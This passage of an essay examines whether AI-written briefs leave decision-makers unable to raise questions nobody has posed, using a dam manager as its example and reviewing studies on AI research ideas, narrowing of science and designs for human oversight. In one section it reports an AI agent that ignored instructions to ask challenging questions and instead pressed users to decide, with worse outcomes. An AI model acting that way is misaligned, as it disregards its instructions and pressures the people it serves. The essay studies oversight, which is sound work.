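Defenders can reply that the manager needn't call anyone if an engineer has a standing duty to inspect the dam. This largely meets the objection, provided the engineer still looks at the dam. If the engineer also works from the AI system's briefs, both people are approving information the same system selected. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that people serving as experts should aim to evaluate the evidence themselves, even though inquiry is a social activity.

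Heidari and Mohseni add that when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it required usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers. They say AI can leave a gap in human understanding, and they contrast this with the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. The computer checked more cases than anyone could survey, but mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program.

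### Asking for more detail

An AI system can explain any line of a brief, at any hour and at whatever level the reader needs. It also spares the reader the embarrassment that worried van der Meij's pupils. For a manager who already wonders about the wall, this is better than either the brief or the 300-page report.

It does much less for a manager who, like the operators at Three Mile Island, sees no reason to ask. Defenders can suggest that the manager ask "What have I not asked about?" every Monday. But then the AI system has to bring up the wall, so the argument depends on how good AI systems are at raising questions.

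Asking an AI system may also prevent a conversation that would have taught someone else something. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has declined this year as AI agents handle more of these problems, and one team has stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. The researchers probably get help faster. But a colleague who hears the same complaint from five people may realise that the problems share a cause, and an agent that fixes each one separately may not alert anyone to it. OpenAI doesn't report whether this has happened.

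### AI systems that raise questions

The best argument for sufficiency is that AI systems could raise more unposed decisions than any human organisation has. A system could compare every inspection report with the records of past dam failures and generate a thousand what-if questions overnight, which ministries don't do. Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to direct research, accept that AI can suggest possible questions faster than any human team. People are also far from perfect at this, as the participants who forgot nearly half of their own objectives showed.

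A system that proposes questions must also select them, because no manager can read a thousand each morning. If it sends ten, the question about the wall may be among the 990 it leaves out. Using another system to check that selection leads back to the regress of filters. Defenders can reply that ten questions are still more than the manager had before. That reply seems right if the ten are good and varied and the manager doesn't take them for a complete list.

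A brief that includes the statement "nobody has decided whether to repair the wall" contains more than the spillway decision requires. So this argument supports adding such statements to decision-sufficient explanations, and doesn't show that those explanations are enough by themselves.

### How good are the questions?

The most relevant experiments concern research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language technology to write one proposal each. A system built on the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know the source of each proposal rated the AI proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human proposals 4.84. The specialists probably did not submit their best work, since 37 of them thought of their idea during the study.

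The system generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It was also hard to tell which ideas were good. The best AI judge could separate the top-rated quarter from the bottom-rated quarter with 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how well the ideas worked in practice. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI idea, and each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project. New reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing whether the idea came from a human or an AI.

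| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Some of the fall was to be expected, because the AI ideas started higher and such ratings are noisy. Still, the study suggests that an AI system's questions can look better than they are until somebody investigates them. A manager who received many such impressive questions could spend all the time saved by the briefs following them up.

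Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer systems can test their own ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to two training methods for small language models, run the experiments, and use the results to propose further changes. On one task, the AI models' changes raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student on a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the other task, their changes cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

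The researchers also tried rewarding a model for proposing ideas that worked. Its average result improved, but its best result did not. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. An AI system that learns to raise questions managers find useful might similarly settle on a few safe ones. For example, it could get good ratings for asking about the rain gauge every week.

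In both tasks, people had chosen the problem and the measure of success. Jing (2026) similarly points out in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* that a benchmark for AI-written research reports tests whether a system can find and connect the evidence for a given question, but not whether it can change the question. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) comes closer to having AI raise questions, with a system designed to help before there is a question. A person still provides the starting point, which is something that has inspired them, sometimes in an unrelated field. The system's proposals scored higher for novelty and impact than those of a model with an ordinary prompt, but lower for feasibility.

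Defenders can fairly object that the dam manager doesn't need novel research ideas. Most unposed decisions are mundane, and a question like "When did anyone last inspect the wall?" would score low for novelty. A system with good records of how dams fail could probably raise such questions more reliably than a busy ministry. The studies give more reason to doubt that it would raise kinds of questions nobody has written down.

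### A narrower range of questions

Even if each question is good, a field may lose something when everyone gets their questions from similar systems. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett make this argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They worry that science will produce more while scientists understand less, and describe three illusions. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand something because an AI tool predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. And they may believe the tools have no point of view, although the tools reflect their data and the people who made them.

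The illusion about hypotheses is especially relevant here, because people who have it don't see that any questions are missing. The manager with ten good questions every morning could have this illusion. Messeri and Crockett's paper is an argument and doesn't measure how common the illusions are.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine AI models. For each paper, the models saw the titles and abstracts of a few earlier works that had probably led to it, then proposed their own idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human ideas were more often about explaining something, measuring it or dealing with a risk.

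The task probably exaggerated this difference, because the prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encouraged them to make connections. Published papers are also a selected group of human ideas. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models, scored slightly better than the human papers at identifying a precise obstacle, so the AI ideas weren't simply vague. The result fits the worry about range quite well, because ideas that look good individually can still be too similar as a group.

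In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that had used AI. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of papers that didn't. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields.

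This correlation shows that work using AI is more concentrated than other work, but not that a scientist who starts using AI asks narrower questions. Hao and colleagues found that AI work clusters where data are abundant, so the result may largely reflect where the tools are usable. Papers that use AI may also look alike partly because their abstracts describe similar methods. And since these papers make up only 0.75% of the total, they could cluster in a few areas without science as a whole losing any topics.

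Hao and colleagues admit that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Following the same scientists before and after they adopted AI would be a better test, especially if a tool reached some fields earlier than others for reasons unrelated to what those fields study. Most of the period they studied predates language models, and they call their results for recent systems preliminary. Still, the study doesn't support the hope that AI tools automatically broaden what scientists work on.

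Heidari and Mohseni accept that the evidence of narrowing comes from current tools, and that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. A developer could design a system for the dam to do this, for example by assuming each week that a different part has failed.

### Who answers for the choice?

In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni proposed that a named researcher should be accountable for each question pursued. AI may suggest questions, but the researcher must endorse the chosen one for reasons they can state, and must have real authority to reject the suggestions. The proposal doesn't require the researcher to have thought of the question, because nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI system ranked first.

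Heidari and Mohseni would want people to help choose the questions even if an AI system knew perfectly what people value. They compare this to an election, where even a machine that predicted the winner with certainty wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Critics can point out that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni agree, but see this as a reason to include more people.

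The proposal gives the public someone to question about the research that is done, but it makes nobody accountable for questions that never came up. The dam manager could sign for the spillway every week, with good reasons each time, and would have no line to sign for the wall because nobody had asked about it.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own research. In September 2026 it said that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas and results to pursue. It also said that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its AI agents write, and that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

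This is a company's account of itself, but it suggests that even the people with the best access to AI still choose the questions themselves. The share of text is a weak measure of influence, though, because an agent could suggest in one sentence a direction that a team then follows for a year. The people who approved that direction would still be setting the priorities in the sense OpenAI describes.

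### Several AI critics

One AI system might miss a question, so a ministry could have several systems criticise the brief. As with filters, how much this helps depends on how independent the systems are of one another.

Goldman discusses the same problem with human experts. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and the manager has no opinion beforehand. If the adviser says the wall is safe, the manager should be 80% confident that it is. If a second adviser, equally good and fully independent, agrees, the manager's confidence should rise to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second adviser repeats whatever the first says, it should stay at 80%. Goldman concludes that a repeated opinion adds no weight.

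Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that people may choose carefully whom to copy. If a colleague repeats what the first adviser said only after checking that adviser's record, this gives the manager some evidence about the adviser. But an AI system that repeats a claim because it was common in its training data has made no such check.

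Raising a question differs from agreeing on an answer because only one critic has to think of the wall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI critic notices half of the open questions it is able to notice. The table shows the share of questions that at least one critic notices, first if the critics share no blind spot, and then if all of them always miss the same fifth of the questions.

| Number of AI critics | No shared blind spot | One question in five invisible to all |
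|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 88% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 79.9% |

If the AI critics share a blind spot, an eleventh would add only about 0.04 percentage points. An outsider who notices one question in ten, whatever its kind, would add 2 points, about 50 times as much. The outsider is far worse than any single AI critic and is useful only because the outsider misses different questions.

So an independent critic must be about as likely to notice a question the others have missed as any other question. Buying systems from different companies doesn't guarantee this if they learned from much of the same public text. All of them may miss a type of dam failure that nobody has written up. The nine models that Chen and colleagues tested came from several companies, and all of them favoured ideas that connect existing work. This doesn't prove they would miss the same dangers, but it is a reason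 not to count them as nine separate opinions.

Human engineers also share textbooks and blind spots, so we can't expect any critics to be completely independent. A ministry could still make AI critics less alike by giving them different evidence. One could read the raw sensor data, another the photographs of the wall, and a third the letters from farmers, all before seeing the brief or one another's comments. To check whether they still miss the same things, the ministry would again need a list of problems found in some other way.

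### Using the time saved

A manager who saves two hours each working day by reading briefs instead of full reports gains about 440 hours a year, or eleven working weeks. That is enough time to take a course on how dams fail, walk along the wall every week, and talk to people downstream. A manager who did this might understand the dam better than one who read every report, so briefs could increase broad understanding.

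But a brief doesn't make people use the time it saves for study. The ministry might decide that one manager can now handle three dams. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Neither finding shows how people used time they had saved, since more productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and OpenAI's computing power has also grown. But both fit the expectation that people who can work faster will produce more of the same kind of work.

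Defenders can answer that this is a fault of management, since an employer could reserve some of the hours for study, and without the briefs there would be no hours to reserve. That is a good reply if the employer means to reserve them. But the benefit then comes from a rule about working time, which the ministry would have to keep even when another dam needs a manager.

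## Which measures keep people able to raise new questions?

A rule that gives the dam manager time to study will achieve little if the manager spends the time rereading briefs. Researchers and regulators have tried or proposed more specific measures, such as designing AI systems to ask questions and having pilots regularly switch off the autopilot. Most of the experiments measured whether people rejected a wrong recommendation or kept a skill. We can learn much less from them about whether people notice a decision that no one has raised, an error in the model or a fault in the relevance filter.

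### AI systems that ask questions

A *reflection machine* is a decision-support system that presents questions to the person making the decision. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible questions into ten types. If a system recommends surgery, for example, its questions for the physician might include whether a symptom matters for this patient, what other treatments are possible, what the patient would prefer, and whether the training data included enough people like the patient.

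Many of these questions concern the data and assumptions behind a recommendation, so they could expose a model error. Others could bring up a decision that nobody has posed. A manager who has to say what might go wrong if the spillway stays open for three days may think of the wall. Filter faults are harder to find this way. One medical expert whom Fischer and colleagues consulted said it is hard to ask about data that the dataset doesn't contain. For such cases they suggest general questions, such as whether the physician considered all the relevant information, but a manager who trusts the brief can just answer yes.

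Fischer and colleagues left testing the questions' effect to later work. They informally consulted two medical and three education researchers, who expected the questions to help, though the medical researchers added that questions should not irritate people. At a presentation, another education researcher said the sample questions closely resembled ones teachers already ask themselves. An educational experiment came closer to measuring new questions. Learners whose AI assistant asked guiding questions reported more reflection and independent thinking, but the research questions they wrote were not detectably better than those of learners with another kind of AI guidance.

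Telling an AI system to challenge people also doesn't ensure that it will. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines an AI agent that guided people's reflection in a randomised trial. The agent was instructed to ask gently challenging questions but almost never did. It did press people to decide, and this was its only behaviour associated with a worse outcome. People who answered the same decision questions in a journal showed no such harm. The agent may have pressed hardest on people who were already struggling, so the association doesn't prove that pressure caused the harm. The paper recommends that an agent ask for a decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. That seems sensible for the dam manager too, since admitting ignorance about the wall is often the first step towards an inspection.

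### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. His proposal, *evaluative AI*, works like Prudence. For example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions might highlight three of seven possible conditions. The doctor would then choose one, look at the evidence for and against it, and move on to another.

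Strong evidence against the manager's favoured option may reveal a mistake in the manager's understanding of the dam. But the evidence comes from the AI system's own model and has passed through its filter, so a fault in either can go unnoticed. Evaluative AI also comes in too late to help with a decision that nobody has posed. Miller lists ten issues involved in any decision, but he sets aside the first, why anyone needs to make a decision at all, as less relevant to AI research. Later he suggests that systems could highlight anomalous events and offer options people haven't considered, which would help more with the wall than evidence about the spillway would.

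Miller also co-wrote the paper with the most favourable test, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). In it, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI model was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Average time |
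|---|---|---|---|
| The model's recommendation and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, without the recommendation | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

The people in the last row also gave the most accurate probabilities. But a model that is wrong half the time makes scepticism look good. Suppose the model were right about 95% of houses and people kept agreeing and disagreeing at the same rates. Those who saw recommendations would get at least 78% of the prices right, and those who saw evidence on all three would get at most 74%. (People would probably trust a better model more, so the real gap could be smaller.)

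People could also reach the wrong answer by following the evidence. In a smaller follow-up, one house had a high price, but its evidence favoured a medium price and counted against a high one. Everyone who saw evidence on all three prices chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He paid 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. People with evaluative AI had the least accurate estimates on average, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. They took 52 seconds per stranger, compared with 41 for people working alone. They had to click to see the evidence, which Le and colleagues had shown from the start, and only 63% clicked in every round.

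Kornowicz also asked people how they had made their estimates. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the facts on average, and those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The evaluative AI group may have considered fewer facts, or they may have written about the AI system instead, as about half of them did. If they considered fewer facts, a tool meant to make people explore may have narrowed what they looked at.

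### Explanations that prompt thought

An AI system can also phrase its usual explanation as a question. Instead of saying "The patient has the flu because of a headache", it could ask whether a headache means the patient has the flu. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 204 participants in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). Those who got questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than those who got ordinary explanations or no feedback. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, the questions also made people more eager to check information against other sources.

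For the dam manager, the wish to check other sources may matter more than the logic, because only a source outside the brief can reveal what the filter dropped. But the study measured only the wish to check, and busy people don't always act on it. The flaws in the study were also in statements that people could see. The question "Does heavy rain mean the spillway should open?" might lead the manager to a false assumption in the brief, but nothing in the question points to the repair that the filter dropped. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to designers but advises them to test it with their own users, because measures against over-reliance can backfire.

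A *contrastive explanation* predicts the answer a person would give and explains how the AI system's reasoning differs. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who received such explanations improved their decision-making skills more than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This is one of the few results on AI design that bear directly on deskilling.

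The method could also help the patient who buys a useless cold medicine. A contrastive explanation would bring up the recovery rate for untreated colds because the patient is certain of the wrong figure: "You probably think few untreated colds clear up quickly, but half of them do." This works only if the system predicts the patient's belief correctly and has the correct rate itself. If it has the same wrong rate as the patient, it will find no contrast to explain.

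### An engineer on every shift

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to have a *shift technical adviser*. The adviser needed a science or engineering degree, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. While the operators worked through their procedures, the adviser was supposed to stand back and work out what was happening in the reactor.

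Such an adviser is well placed to catch a model error, like the operators' belief that a rising water level meant too much water. The adviser's ordinary duties also included reviewing operating experience. An adviser who had read about the valve that stuck open at another plant in 1977 might have asked what the crew would do if the same thing happened at their plant, before anyone had to decide. Because the adviser can look at the instruments directly, a poor summary also does less damage.

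It is hard to say how much advisers have affected safety, because the regulator also changed training, procedures and control rooms at about the same time. In 1985 the Commission allowed plants to combine the adviser's role with that of a senior operator. A crew can't easily ignore an engineer who is also in charge, but an engineer who is running the response has less opportunity to stand back from it.

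This requires a qualified person on every shift, even though most nights bring no emergency to assess. A dam that needs only one manager could hardly justify that, but several dams could share an engineer on call. The manager would then have to recognise when to call, whereas an adviser in a control room can speak up without being asked.

### Flying by hand

Airline pilots spend most of a flight monitoring automation. To keep pilots from losing their flying skills, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let them fly by hand more often when conditions allow, and European regulators gave similar advice. If the work by Kessel and Wickens on detecting failures holds for aircraft, flying by hand may also help pilots notice when the automation goes wrong.

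A 2014 simulator study suggests that what pilots practise matters. The psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann later tested 126 airline pilots and found that fine control depended on recent practice. Hand-flying is therefore still worthwhile, though moving the controls doesn't by itself give pilots practice at the mental tasks.

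The equivalent for the dam manager would be to spend a week each quarter judging raw inspection reports without briefs, rather than working the spillway gates by hand.

Hand-flying adds to the crew's workload, so pilots do it mainly in good weather and quiet airspace, where they meet few of the problems that make practice valuable. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general also reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had no good way to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

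### Friction and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several measures for people who supervise AI agents. Some add deliberate friction, such as requiring the overseer to record their own view before seeing the AI system's, or to answer a question like "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a risky step. Others are organisational: breaks, regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody oversees output they stand to benefit from.

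Recording a view first should help with model errors. A manager who has written "the reservoir will rise by a metre" has made a prediction that can be checked against what happens. But this won't help with problems in the wall if the form asks only about the spillway. Rotating managers may help more with such problems, since newcomers can catch errors that insiders miss, provided the outgoing manager doesn't hand over a complete set of answers on the first day. Rotation also moves people away just as they are getting to know the dam, so a ministry might do better to overlap two managers for a few months.

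Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of these measures. Miller reviews experiments on friction, including ones that made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Friction slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and people liked it least of the designs tested. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the problem with users' preferences, and point out that breaks, rotation and audits work even when an overseer's judgement is already poor.

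Adding checks everywhere can also reduce an overseer's motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues ran only four workshops and did not measure how many errors each approach caught. Overseers who look only where the AI is known to be weak could also miss a new weakness.

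### Rejected material and planted omissions

The manager could set aside two hours a month to read what the filter rejected. This would mainly address the filter, but it would also restore some of the incidental learning that came from reading inspection reports for other reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether this prompts questions.

A random sample will rarely include the one important finding, or two findings that matter only together. The manager could partly solve this by choosing one subject each month and reading everything rejected about it over the past year. When the subject was the wall, the manager would read about the damp patch, the farmer's complaint and the spillway's position together. But this works only if somebody puts the wall on the list of subjects. Keeping some of the time for random reading could bring up subjects that nobody listed.

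Planted omissions, like the fictitious defect in the test of overseers, would show whether the reading works. Airports run a similar test by using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, though the manager would have to notice something missing rather than something visible. A few trials can reveal a serious problem, since a manager who notices half of such omissions would miss four in a row only one time in 16. People may start to treat real alarms as tests, so the ministry should plant few defects and reveal each one soon afterwards.

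### A reserve of people who understand the domain

If keeping every manager broadly informed is too expensive, a country could maintain a small group of people in each domain who still do the work without relying on briefs. They would visit dams, read raw reports and ask whatever they liked. Of these measures, this one probably comes closest to covering every failure, because the group would have its own information, its own model of how dams fail and no fixed list of decisions. It has not been tested directly. Fischer and colleagues cite research in which appointing a devil's advocate improved the decisions of human groups, but a devil's advocate usually argues about a decision that is already being considered.

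The required size of the group depends on how much its members need to see for themselves. Suppose ten engineers are responsible for 200 dams. Each engineer has 20 dams and can spend about 11 working days a year on each one, which is enough for a proper visit. Two engineers would have only about two days per dam, and they would soon ask for briefs instead. Suppose also that training takes eight years and an engineer then serves for 20. A group of ten loses one member every two years, so it needs four people in training at any time, or up to eight if half of them drop out. Maintaining a reserve of ten therefore means supporting at least 14 people and finding trainees for a job that AI systems appear to do already.

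A bigger group isn't always better. If there is too little work for everyone, its members will lose practice too. Ten people who studied with the same professor may also share that professor's blind spots.

A ministry that chooses the members may prefer people who don't cause trouble, while members who choose their successors may prefer people like themselves. It seems safer to reserve some places for the profession and some for people who live below the dams, and to give none to the company that supplies the AI system. Exam results shouldn't decide who is chosen, since Raz and Kenett's better questioners tended to score lower.

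Even a good question may have no effect. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers who knew its booster rockets argued that the cold could stop the seals from working. Managers listened but went ahead with the launch, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. The engineers had the knowledge and raised the question in time, but they had no power to insist on an answer.

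The reserve could have the power to stop a decision, but then a mistaken worry might keep a spillway closed during a flood. In most cases, it may be enough to require the ministry to answer each of the reserve's questions in writing by a set date, and to let the reserve publish the questions and answers. Officials could still give bad answers, but they would have to sign them. The reserve would have to choose its questions carefully to keep this right useful, because a ministry that gets 500 a year will start giving them all the same stock answer.

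### Will anyone keep these measures?

These measures take time or money, so a company that skips them can undercut one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment relies on this kind of pressure. Users may add to this pressure, since they tend to dislike the designs that make them think.

Some of the measures hardly slow anything down. The reserve works alongside the manager, and the monthly reading doesn't delay the spillway. Two hours a month is also only about 5% of the 440 hours a year that briefs could save. The objection applies more strongly to friction at the moment of decision, which is a reason to use that friction only for steps that are hard to reverse.

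A harder problem is that the benefits are rare. Suppose a measure costs a dam owner $10,000 a year and prevents a failure that would have a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 million. The measure is worth $20,000 a year on average, but an owner who drops it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure, saving $100,000 and looking like the better manager. An insurer with 500 such dams would expect ten failures a year without the measure, so it has the evidence and the motive to insist on it. Relying on insurers works for dangers they already know how to price, but works badly for questions nobody has asked.

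A company might also decide that its AI system has become too reliable to need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that good user ratings can't establish that a system is this reliable, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

Regulators can require the measures of everyone, as they did with the shift technical adviser, so that no one gains a competitive advantage by skipping them. But a rule can ensure that a person is present without ensuring that the person keeps raising questions, so it would need something like planted omissions to back it up. It also applies only within the regulator's country. That matters little for dams, which can't move abroad, but a company whose AI agents write software has competitors in many countries, and its customers may go to whichever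 one delivers first.
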